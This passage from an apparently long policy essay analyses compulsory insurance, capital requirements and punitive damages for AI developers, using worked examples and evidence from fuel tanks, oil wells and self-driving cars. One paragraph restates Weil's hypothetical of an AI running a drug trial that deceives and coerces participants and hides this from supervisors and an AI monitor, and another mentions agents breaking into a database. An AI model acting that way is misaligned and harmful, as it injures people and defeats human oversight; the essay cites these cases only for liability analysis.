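So a mandate can make a careful company careless. But even when insurers can't check how careful a company is, a mandate can keep some products off the market that do more harm than they earn. Without insurance, the company with $20 million would sell a product that earned $3 million and did $10 million of expected harm. It wouldn't if it had to pay a $10 million premium. The same premium also keeps some worthwhile products off the market. If a product earns $7 million and its full cost with the programme is $5 million, it is worth selling, but a company that had to pay $10 million for insurance would lose money on it.

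When insurers cannot see how careful a customer is, they usually make the customer pay the first part of any claim, called a deductible. Here, the deductible would have to be more than $37.5 million before the programme was worth its cost. The company with $20 million couldn't pay that, so a deductible fails for the companies that most need a mandate.

The usual rule, which Shavell analyses, lets a company count its own assets toward the required amount and insure only the rest, so richer companies need less insurance. The company with $50 million would buy about $51 million of cover, keep most of its own money at stake and keep the programme. A startup with almost no assets would still have to insure nearly the full amount.

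Shavell adds that these requirements tend to do harm when the victims are the company's own customers, who can take the danger into account when they buy. Customers would in effect be buying their own insurance through a higher price, and it would be expensive because part of every premium goes to lawyers and claims handling. The clinics are in a different position because they are outsiders, not customers. Even with testing and live monitoring, the appointment-booking agent does them an expected $200,000 of damage a year. Under strict liability with compulsory insurance, the premium includes that sum, and the agent's users eventually pay most of it.

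### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Insurance by itself weakens the incentive to take care, so it can make companies safer only if the insurer corrects some other cause of carelessness. Trout's framework starts with a company that takes the right amount of care, then adds the pressures that distort it, such as too few assets, a race against rivals, overconfidence and the hope of a government bailout. Moral hazard from the insurance reduces care further, while the insurer's efforts increase it. Compulsory insurance makes the public safer if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

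An insurer can set each customer's premium according to risk, monitor and coach customers, refuse to cover those that don't follow a safety code, and investigate claims and reject them if the customer broke the policy's terms. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. Rejecting a claim punishes a careless company but can leave the victim with nothing, so a mandate would have to specify when the insurer must pay the victim anyway and then recover the money from the company.

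Trout expects compulsory insurance to bring little benefit for small accidents and for harm to customers, where market pressure already helps. He expects much more benefit for catastrophes that hit outsiders. He thinks frontier developers do too little safety research because it is expensive and rivals can use the results without paying. One developer's disaster would also damage every other developer's reputation, and young, venture-backed companies tend to have overconfident founders.

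Trout therefore recommends making a few large developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A single insurer could not lose customers to a competitor with laxer conditions, and it would get the full benefit of any research it paid for. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because the money stays with the same owner and no outsider has a reason to check the company's precautions. Trout also thinks insurance works best if the law makes one party liable without proof of fault, because the insurer then knows in advance whose accidents it is covering.

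Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), could gain from a mandate. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he did the research before joining the company and that it did not pay for the work.

The developers' new wealth weakens his argument, since the richest could now pay a $20 billion judgment themselves. Suppose five such developers form a mutual and share every large loss equally. One is considering a $300 million safeguard that would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident by 5 percentage points. If the developer had to pay for its own accidents, the safeguard would save it an expected $1 billion, so it would buy the safeguard. As a member of the mutual, it would save only $200 million, which is less than the safeguard's price, so it would prefer not to buy it.

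The other four would save $800 million between them, so they have a strong reason to insist on the safeguard. Their ability to do so depends on what the mutual is allowed to inspect and punish. Its strongest threat is to refuse cover, but when insurance is compulsory, that would shut down a competitor. Members might be too willing to do this to a rival, or might go easy on each other because each expects to need leniency later. For accidents that a developer can afford, the value of pooling therefore depends on how well the mutual is managed. Pooling is more useful for accidents that would bankrupt any single member.

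Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related proposal to make AI developers share liability for damages that one of them could not pay. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, and they might voluntarily set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms did. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout and AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, propose that a mutual owned by frontier developers should enforce standards, pool safety research and have members review each other's incidents. They argue that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, so nobody investigates what went wrong. Character.AI's confidential settlement with the families is an example.

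### What went wrong with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest existing product to AI insurance, and people disagree about whether it made anyone safer. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits it with better security at "countless enterprises", because insurers send applicants a long questionnaire and charge lower premiums to those with good safeguards.

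Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reached the opposite conclusion in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Allen's summary in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), they found that insurers competed on price and coverage, required little security, and enforced those requirements unevenly. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have financed the criminals who caused the losses.

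Schwarcz and Wolff's account is more convincing because companies fill in their own questionnaires. According to EconoFact, an insurer often needs deep technical expertise and intrusive access to a company's systems to judge its security properly. An insurer that pays for such access has to raise its prices, and may then lose the customer to a competitor that only sends a form. Cyber insurers were therefore mostly in Shavell's second case, where the insurer cannot observe how much care the customer takes.

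Trout replies, in a post republished by LawAI, that insurers profit from every reduction in risk once they have sold a policy. Their limited capital also gives them a reason to avoid large losses. He points to car insurers, which have paid for safety training, devices that monitor driving and research on headlights. But car insurers see a huge number of similar accidents each year, so they can work out fairly quickly which headlights prevent them. An AI insurer may see only a handful of serious accidents, each involving a different model.

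The cost of inspection also matters much more for startups than for the developers Trout has in mind. Suppose a proper inspection of an AI agent costs $50,000. For the booking agent, the two worthwhile safeguards cost $300,000 a year and prevent $800,000 of expected damage, so an inspection that gets the company to adopt them easily pays for itself. If another agent carried a twentieth of the risk, and its safeguards were equally cheap relative to that risk, they would prevent only $40,000 of damage. That is less than the cost of the inspection, so the insurer will have the company fill out a form instead.

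### Fuel tanks, reactors and rockets

Petrol stations provide the best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents. Federal rules require the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay to clean up a leak. Many states let owners meet this requirement through a public fund, which typically charged everyone similar fees however old or leaky their tanks were. Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, and owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks.

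Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed petrol stations and other sites over 14 years. They found that the switch to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners closed or replaced their worst tanks to lower their premiums.

Tanks fit Shavell's first case because an insurer can easily find out their age, material and leak-detection equipment. An AI agent is harder to assess because one that passes a test in March may behave differently after an update in April. The study shows that small businesses respond when the premium depends on something they can change. But it compared private insurance with a public fund that charged careful and careless owners much the same, so it doesn't show whether insured owners take more care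 than uninsured ones.

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring catastrophes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor and about $16 billion in total. So each utility has a financial interest in how well the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual property insurer considers the institute's ratings.

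It is hard to tell how much of this came from insurance. A federal regulator licenses every reactor and can close a dangerous one, and the utilities had good reason to fear that another accident would turn the public against all of them. The law also caps their liability, which weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Allen points out that there are only about a hundred reactors, at known locations, and that an accident happens at one of them. A flaw in a widely used AI model could do damage at thousands of businesses on the same day.

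Rocket companies are the closest match to AI startups because many of them rely on venture capital. Before the government licenses a commercial launch, it calculates the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The company must insure that amount, or show that it can pay it, up to a limit of $500 million. If the world's insurers offer less than that at a reasonable price, the company only has to buy what they offer. SpaceX and Rocket Lab both grew under this rule, so compulsory insurance need not drive venture investors away from a dangerous industry.

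The launch rule probably does more to compensate victims than to prevent accidents, because the government also sets safety rules and can refuse a licence. It would be hard to copy for AI because the potential losses are harder to estimate. Engineers can estimate where the pieces of a failed rocket will fall and how many people live there. Nobody can calculate the one-in-ten-million loss from an AI agent that might break into other people's computers, and for a frontier model that loss might be far above any limit an insurer would accept.

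### What AI companies can buy in late 2026

Insurers have been removing AI from ordinary business policies. The organization that drafts standard policy wording in the United States introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80 percent of those applications, according to Allen. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. In July the drafting organization confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents too.

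Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but with low coverage limits. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC insures only companies that meet its own safety standard, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. Cyber insurers mostly failed to monitor their customers this way. However, a company that sells both the standard and the policy may be tempted to relax the standard as competition grows.

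Compulsory insurance of $50 million would raise what a victim could collect from a startup with $5 million to $55 million. Frontier developers need far more cover and cannot get it. OpenAI's reported cover of at most $300 million would pay at most 1.5% of a $20 billion judgment. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

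Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the warning alone proves little, but the size of the policies on offer supports it.

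Insurers are cautious partly because AI accidents might all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 startups, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $10 million accident, and charges each its expected loss of $200,000. If the accidents are independent, about twenty startups will have one each year, and the $200 million in premiums will roughly cover them. But if all the startups build on the same model and that model has a dangerous flaw, there may be no accidents for decades and then 1,000 in one week. The average loss is the same, but the insurer would owe $10 billion and have collected only $200 million in premiums that year. So even if a government made every startup buy insurance, the insurers themselves could be judgment-proof.

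The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. According to Allen, they argue that existing policies already cover some claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. They are probably right about ordinary claims against single companies. The comparison with cyber insurance is less reassuring about safety, because that market grew without making customers much more careful.

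Allen proposes four measures, none of which is a mandate. The government would collect reports of AI incidents so that insurers could estimate how often accidents happen. State and federal officials would work out how broad the exclusions should be. Congress would prepare a layered catastrophe scheme modelled on Price-Anderson, and governments would license independent organizations to verify AI systems. For the catastrophe scheme, he cites an industry report that suggested about $500 million of private insurance for each company, followed by an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) had proposed compulsory insurance for frontier developers, together with an industry pool for recurring, smaller losses. Developers with as much cash as Anthropic have little need for a pool that covers smaller losses, so a pool for larger ones makes more sense.

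Incident reports are the easiest of Allen's measures to support, and Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make them compulsory. Insurers could also estimate their losses from hypothetical AI disasters. Each year the US Treasury describes a terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. A similar exercise for AI would at least show which insurers had promised more than they could pay, though they would still be guessing how likely the disaster was.

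The plan for licensed verifiers is more controversial. Fathom, the non-profit that developed it, paid for Allen's paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once shopped around for generous credit ratings. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory insurance because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check, and that insurers could use their reports.

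Verification and insurance can work together, but some of the bills would make that harder. Ohio's bill would presume that a verified company was not liable for the risks its verifier had examined, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct. An insurer that expects few successful claims has little reason to check whether the company is as safe as its certificate suggests. Connecticut's pilot scheme, due to start in July 2027, would give verification only some weight as evidence in court.

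### What a premium does to a venture fund

A mandate would make a venture fund pay for risk at all its startups, including those that will fail. Suppose each of the twenty startups in the earlier $100 million fund sells something like the booking agent for two years. A startup that uses testing and live monitoring pays $300,000 a year for these safeguards and $200,000 a year for insurance. That comes to $1 million over two years, or $20 million for the whole fund. If the fund supplies this money and still receives $325 million, its profit falls from $225 million to $205 million, and the venture firm's share falls from $45 million to $41 million.

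If the startups skipped the safeguards, an insurer that could check for them would charge each startup $1 million a year, and the fund would pay $40 million. Safety at the ten startups that later fail is now worth money to the fund, because their premiums come out of its investment before they fail. Real premiums would be higher, since insurers have costs and want a profit.

The effect is larger where the possible harm is larger. The earlier startup would probably fail but could do $200 million of harm whether or not it did, and its owners skipped a $5 million safety programme. With full insurance, the programme would cut the premium from $20 million to $4 million, so the owners would buy it. No specialist insurer currently offers that startup close to $200 million of cover. With $50 million of cover, the programme would save $4 million in premiums and a little more in damages if the startup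 succeeded, which is still slightly less than the programme costs.

Insurance would not stop investors from hurrying. If the programme also delays the launch, it costs the owners $20 million and saves them only $16 million in premiums. An insurer could refuse to cover the startup without the programme, but it has no financial reason to do so if it can charge a fair price for the extra risk.

The type of policy determines whether investors can still escape the cost of harm by selling early. An occurrence policy covers harm done while it is in force, even if the victim sues years later. The owners at the time of the harm pay for it through their premiums, and the victim can collect even after the company has closed. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force, so later owners pay for harm that emerges slowly, or nobody does if the startup has closed and stopped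 paying premiums. Testudo, one of the new AI insurers, sells claims-made policies. Insurers prefer them for new risks because they don't have to guess what people will sue over in ten years. At Character.AI, an occurrence policy would have made an insurer responsible for a claim the investors had left behind, if the policy covered it.

A mandate also changes which startups get funding. A risk-based premium makes a risky strategy more expensive from the first year if it endangers outsiders, but not if it endangers only the investors' money. Existing liability law rarely makes that distinction until somebody has been hurt.

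### If no insurer will sell

If insurers refuse to cover a product, a strict mandate bans it. Allen compares this to oil tankers, which cannot dock without insurance. A ban is the right result if insurers refuse because they have assessed the product and found it too dangerous, but not if they refuse because they have no data, which is a large part of the reason for most AI products in 2026. The mandate might also favour the richest developers, which could meet it from their own assets if the law allowed.

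The launch rule avoids amounting to a ban by requiring only as much insurance as the market offers at a reasonable price. For AI startups, that would currently mean $25 million to $50 million in coverage. This would be enough for many accidents involving a single clinic or hacked database, and it would give an insurer with money at stake the chance to ask about safeguards. Insurers could still exclude hacking by AI agents or other dangerous uses, so the law would have to list what a policy must cover.

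Investors could supply some of the missing insurance capacity. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The price of the bonds would publicly show how dangerous investors thought a developer was. But investors, like insurers, would find it hard to judge risks inside a company they cannot inspect.

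The launch rule would do very little at a frontier developer. If insurers would sell no more than the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has, a developer with $200 billion in cash would get cover equal to 0.15 percent of its cash. The premium would be too small to influence when the developer released a model, and the insurer would have too little at stake to pay for a serious inspection of the model.

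## Would minimum capital rules work better than insurance?

Under a minimum capital rule, a company may sell a risky product only if it has at least a set amount of its own money to lose. Compulsory insurance can make a company careless when the insurer cannot see the company's precautions. A capital rule avoids this problem without inspections because the owners bear the loss themselves. But it costs a startup much more than insurance, because money held in reserve cannot be spent on building the product.

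In an earlier example, a product had a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm, and a $3 million safety programme cut the chance to 2 percent. Under strict liability, the programme was worth buying only for companies with more than $37.5 million to lose. Suppose the law also requires companies to hold $40 million in capital.

| Company's assets | No rule | Full insurance, insurer can check | Full insurance, insurer cannot check | $40m capital requirement |
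|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m, and can raise $20m more | No care | Care | No care | Care |
| $20m, and cannot raise more | No care | Care | No care | Stays out |
| $50m | Care | Care | No care | Care |

In Shavell's 2005 model, a company's assets are fixed, so a capital requirement only keeps out companies with too little capital and doesn't change how careful the others are. In Pitchford's model, owners instead respond by putting more money in, and then take more care because they have more to lose. Venture-backed startups can raise money, so both effects would apply to them.

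Shavell proved that when insurers can check how careful a company is, the best insurance requirement works better than the best capital requirement, because the company needs only enough money for the premium. Even when insurers cannot check, insurance may keep fewer good products off the market. In one of his examples, restated here in millions of dollars, an activity has a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm however careful people are. Some people would earn $5 million from it and others $15 million, so only the second group should go ahead. A capital requirement must reach $50 million to discourage the first group, and it also shuts out anyone in the second group who has less than that. Full insurance costs $10 million, which also discourages the first group but lets in anyone in the second who can pay the premium.

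### Why the requirement should be lower than the harm

It might seem natural to require the full $100 million. But Shavell found that the best requirement is always lower than the harm.

In the safety-programme example, a company with $40 million expects to spend $3.8 million on the programme and damages, while the full cost to society is $5 million. It will therefore sell a product that earns $4.5 million, even though that is less than the cost to society. A $100 million capital requirement would prevent that sale, but it would also stop a company with $40 million from selling a product that earns $8 million, which is more than the cost to society.

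The possible loss from wrongly going ahead shrinks as a company's assets approach the harm it could cause. A company with $99 million expects to pay $4.98 million, so society loses at most $20,000 if it wrongly goes ahead. Shutting out such companies would prevent that small loss but might also block some products worth millions. The minimum capital requirement can be higher if companies can easily raise capital, because it then shuts out fewer good ones.

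*Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell, 2002) shows why such rules tend to do harm when the only victims are customers. Suppose a product has a 2 percent chance of doing $10 million of harm to the hospital that buys it, and the seller has $4 million. The hospital expects to bear $120,000 of losses that the seller could not cover, so it will pay that much less than it would pay a rich seller. If the seller can show that it has reduced the risk, it can charge more.

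Shavell argues that customers who cannot judge a product's risk can still take into account that poor companies take less care. A poor company will still take too little care, but customers will buy its product only if it is worth having despite the danger. A capital requirement would only prevent some of these worthwhile sales. Customers don't have to investigate every company's finances, because rich companies will advertise their wealth and customers will assume that companies that don't are poor.

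A hospital with a purchasing department might plausibly consider whether a company could pay damages, but the teenagers who used Character.AI are very unlikely to have done so. Shavell accepts that a minimum capital requirement might help if customers cannot find out a company's assets, but suggests that the government could publish them instead. Publishing them wouldn't do much to help users as young as 14.

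### When care limits the damage

Shavell assumed that care makes an accident less likely. Some precautions for AI agents, such as an automatic shut-off or a cap on how many records an agent can open, instead limit the damage an accident does. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that the requirement may then have to be stricter.

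Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident whatever its developer does. The accident would do $100 million of damage without a shut-off and $20 million with one, and the shut-off costs $1 million. A developer with $25 million could pay for the smaller accident in full. But it expects to spend $3 million with the shut-off, including damages, and only $2.5 million without it, because it cannot lose more than the $25 million it has. So it doesn't install the shut-off. The developer would need at least $30 million for the shut-off to be worth its cost.

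In Kim and Koh's model, companies below that threshold take no care at all, whereas in Shavell's they take somewhat less care as their assets fall. Letting in a company just below the threshold can therefore do a lot of harm. If companies below it would earn less on average than the $10 million of harm they would be expected to cause, the best requirement is the full $30 million, which keeps out every company that would skip the shut-off. A regulator who based the requirement only on the $20 million of damage a careful developer could do would then set it too low.

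### Evidence from Texas oil wells

The best evidence on these rules comes from small oil and gas producers, which can go bankrupt and leave the state to seal their wells. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies the effects of a 2001 Texas law that required every producer to post a bond, a guarantee that money would be available for the cleanup.

Producers had to post bonds when they renewed their annual licences, starting in March 2002. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had bonds with similar producers that did not yet need them. The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* section sets the amounts at $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells and $250,000 for 100 or more. These amounts were modest, but the smallest fifth of producers each earned less than about $27,000 a year, according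 to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*.

About 28 percent of the smallest fifth of producers closed in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17 percent the year before and 8 percent the year after. The rate stayed at about 7 percent among the largest fifth. Oil and gas output at the smallest four-fifths of producers fell by about 5 percent, but most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive wells stopped producing, and Boomhower thinks they may have been doing more harm than good.

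The environmental improvement was much larger than the fall in output:

| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned by departing producers, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 25% |
| Well blowouts, Texas alone | Down 69% |
| Well blowouts, compared with Louisiana | Down 51% |

The evidence for the results on closures and output is stronger than for those on violations and blowouts, which mostly rest on comparing Texas before and after the law. Other things could have changed at the same time, but Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules and found them mainly procedural. Violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, as one would expect if the bonds were the cause. Part of the fall came from the worst small drillers leaving rather than better practice, according to the American Economic Association's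 *Risky business* (2019).

A bond works partly like capital and partly like insurance. The company that issues it, called a surety, pays the state and then tries to recover the money from the producer, so the producer still has its own money at stake. But the surety also checks the producer's finances and safety record before setting a price. Texas therefore combined a capital requirement with some of the screening an insurer does, and its results don't show how well either would work alone.

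The Texas bonds were also far smaller than the harm. Boomhower put the damage from one abandoned well at about $120,000, mostly from the risk of polluted groundwater, though he warns that the estimate depends on many strong assumptions. A producer with ten wells had to post only $2,500 per well. The Texas case supports Shavell's point that a requirement below the harm can be useful, but such a requirement leaves most of the cleanup unfunded. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that the money set aside in 15 states covered less than 2 percent of the projected cleanup cost.

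Companies can also get around a capital requirement by selling the assets that create the liability. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little money were especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue. The transferred wells produced about as much afterwards, but their new owners were less likely to seal them. An AI developer could similarly license a dangerous product to a startup that barely meets the requirement.

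A startup could also get around a capital requirement by pledging its reserve to a secured lender. Texas prevents this by ranking its own claim for environmental costs ahead of secured lenders. A requirement for AI companies would need a similar priority for victims, or a reserve held in a trust that lenders cannot reach.

### California's $5 million rule for self-driving cars

California already has a rule like this for some AI companies. A company testing self-driving cars on public roads must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. It can use insurance, a surety bond or its own assets, according to the draft rules in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Inside Global Tech reports that the new rules the state adopted in April 2026 still require companies to prove they can pay.

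Only the last of the three options is a capital requirement. Under the California Code of Regulations, a company that uses it needs audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million for the previous three years. A startup less than three years old therefore has to buy insurance or a bond. The $5 million applies per company, so a startup testing two cars must show the same net worth as a company testing two thousand. A company that also sells rides or vehicles must provide separate proof for that business.

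One bad crash can cost more than $5 million. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to settle with her. A faulty software update could cause many crashes at once. If it led to twenty crashes costing $10 million each, a company with only the required $5 million could pay 2.5 percent of the total.

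The sum is also too small to affect many safety decisions. If a company has $5 million to lose, cutting the chance of a disastrous crash by one percentage point reduces its expected loss by only $50,000, which would hardly cover an engineer's salary. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, already has far more than $5 million at stake.

California relies mainly on permits to prevent crashes. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must test cars for 50,000 miles, and heavy trucks for 500,000, at each stage before moving to the next. They must also submit a detailed argument that their vehicles are safe, and the state can limit the size of their fleets. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the 2023 crash, which hurt the company far more than a $5 million claim could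 have.

### What a reserve would cost a startup

The company with the appointment-booking agent will pay $200,000 a year for live monitoring only if it has more than about $6.7 million to lose, so a $7 million capital requirement would be enough.

But a startup that raises $5 million plans to spend it. To meet the requirement until its product has left the market and any claims are settled, it would have to raise $12 million and leave $7 million untouched. The hypothetical $100 million fund could then back eight startups instead of twenty. If each startup has a one in twenty chance of becoming a huge success, the chance that the fund backs at least one huge success falls from 64 percent to 34 percent.

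The fund's profit would also fall, from $225 million to $90 million. Its twenty startups returned $325 million, an average of $16.25 million each, so eight would return $130 million. The fund would also have $56 million in reserves and $4 million it never invested, for a total of $190 million, including the $100 million it started with. The $90 million profit leaves out safeguards, damages and interest on the reserves, which might add $27 million over ten years at 4 percent. With compulsory insurance and an insurer that could check, the profit was $205 million even after paying for safeguards.

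This overstates the cost to society, because the reserves are still somebody's savings. The pension funds and endowments that invest in the venture fund could commit extra money and keep it in government bonds, or they could guarantee the $7 million and pay only after an accident. The guarantee would work much like the capped investor liability discussed earlier, without requiring every startup to hold cash in reserve.

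A bond would still tie up much of the cash that a company would otherwise hold as capital. *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, by the insurance broker AssuredPartners, says most sureties ask for collateral worth 50 to 100 percent of the bond and charge 2.5 to 3.5 percent a year. At those rates, a $7 million bond would tie up $3.5 million to $7 million and cost another $175,000 to $245,000 a year. A surety would probably ask an AI startup for the full collateral, because the startup has no long safety record.

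Small oil producers complain that such rules can backfire. One told Cowboy State Daily that higher federal bonds would leave less cash for running the business and for sealing old wells (*Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil*, 2025). A startup might likewise cut its monitoring budget to meet a capital requirement. But without the reserve, the booking company had no financial reason to buy monitoring, so this objection is strongest for startups that already take precautions.

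The reserve would mostly give investors, not founders, more to lose. Investors would supply most of it, and because they are paid first, they would usually get it back if the startup closed without an accident. So the founder of a failing startup would lose little if an accident wiped out the reserve. The requirement therefore works best for precautions that investors can check, such as a monitoring team.

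More dangerous products would need larger reserves. The startup in the earlier example, which would probably fail but could do $200 million of harm whether or not it did, would need about $55 million in reserve before its owners would choose to buy the $5 million safety programme, because they would then have something to lose even if the business failed. A well-funded startup could manage a $55 million reserve, which is about a fifth of what Suno raised in November 2025 ($250 million), but the requirement would effectively ban a startup raising its first $5 million.

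### Would the largest developers benefit?

Rich companies can meet a capital requirement without changing anything. A $20 billion requirement for developers of the most capable models would probably admit the seven that could pay a judgment that large, including Google and Anthropic, and exclude Mistral and Cohere. Anthropic already has about ten times that much, so the rule would protect it from smaller rivals without making it more careful.

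Some loss of competition is acceptable, because Shavell shows that an industry of judgment-proof companies produces too much and charges too little. A minimum capital requirement raises prices and cuts output, which is part of its purpose. Having fewer rivals might also make developers less afraid of losing the market if they delay a release, although the seven richest could keep racing one another.

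In Texas, the companies that took over the small producers' wells had better environmental records. It is less clear that the largest AI developers are safer than the startups they would replace. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face's database in July 2026. Large developers run far more agents than startups do, and the public may hear more about their accidents, so a few famous incidents don't show which group is safer. But a regulator should not assume that moving business to the richest companies reduces the risk.

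### Requirements that grow with the risk

A requirement that grows with a product's reach would be much easier on small startups. Suppose the booking company had to hold $100,000 for each clinic its agent connected to. It would need $300,000 with three clinics and $7 million with seventy. If the fund's ten failed startups never got past three clinics each, they would lock up at most $3 million in total instead of $70 million. The most successful startup would need the largest reserve, but it could also raise the money most easily.

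The capital requirement should rise in small steps. A Texas producer with 99 wells posts a $50,000 bond, and drilling one more well raises it to $250,000. That gives the producer a reason to stop at 99 or to put the next well in a separate company. Requiring a fixed sum for each clinic avoids this. Lawmakers also have to update the amounts. The Texas sums date from 1991, according to GDHM's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*.

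Reach is a poor measure for hacking programs, which can do great damage with few users. Their capital requirement would have to depend on what they can do, perhaps on how many test systems they can break into. A startup that builds on a frontier developer's model could meet a large requirement through a guarantee from that developer. Kim and Koh note that Florida's hazardous-waste rules accept corporate guarantees as well as cash, bonds and insurance. The developer would then have a reason to check the startup, or to refuse its business if checking cost too much.

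Capital requirements are most useful for precautions that a regulator cannot easily observe, and Shavell's case for them assumes that the government cannot observe care. It is easier to find out whether an agent can break into a hospital's records than whether its developer will watch it properly every day for the next two years. Testing what an agent can do may therefore not be enough for a regulator to require the right safeguards directly.

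## Can liability deter harms too large for anyone to pay for?

A $1 trillion disaster would cost more than any AI developer or insurer could pay, so ordinary damages give developers too little reason to prevent one. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge developers for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been catastrophic.

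In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that loss would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

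That award is too small unless the trial was certain to go wrong, because the developer pays only if it does. If the trial had a 10 percent chance of going wrong, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected loss from the catastrophe. To charge for the whole risk, the court has to divide that expected loss by the probability of the smaller accident. If a catastrophe has probability *q* and costs *L*, and the smaller accident has probability *s*, the award should be *qL/s*.

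Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $100 million. If related smaller accidents have a 1 in 100 chance, each must carry $10 billion in punitive damages. The rarer the smaller accidents are, the larger the award has to be:

| Chance of a smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Could a developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1bn | Most frontier developers could |
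| 1 in 100 | $10bn | The richest could |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100bn | A few could, with difficulty |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1tn | None could |

Such awards could change decisions at a rich developer. In an earlier example, a developer with $200 billion in cash could spend $2 billion on a delay that cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If it could lose only its cash, the delay would reduce its expected losses by just $1 billion. Suppose smaller accidents are ten times as likely as the disaster, each would bring $100 billion in punitive damages, and the delay would halve their probability too. The delay would then save another $5 billion and be worth its cost. It still wouldn't be worthwhile if it added a percentage point to the chance that a rival took the whole market, which would cost the shareholders in that example $15 billion.

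Larger awards would not deter a startup with $5 million, or the venture fund behind it. Even a frontier developer might find $10 billion harder to pay than you would expect from its cash. According to Sellers, for example, Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

Weil therefore adds compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors supplied enough spare capital. This would make investors consider the catastrophic risk before the launch. But nobody sells $10 billion of AI cover, and California and New York don't let insurers pay punitive damages. For any developer without billions of its own, the requirement would currently amount to a ban. A ban might be right for a model that could do $1 trillion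 of harm, but it would in effect be a regulator's decision, because someone has to decide how much cover each model needs.

### Constitutional limits

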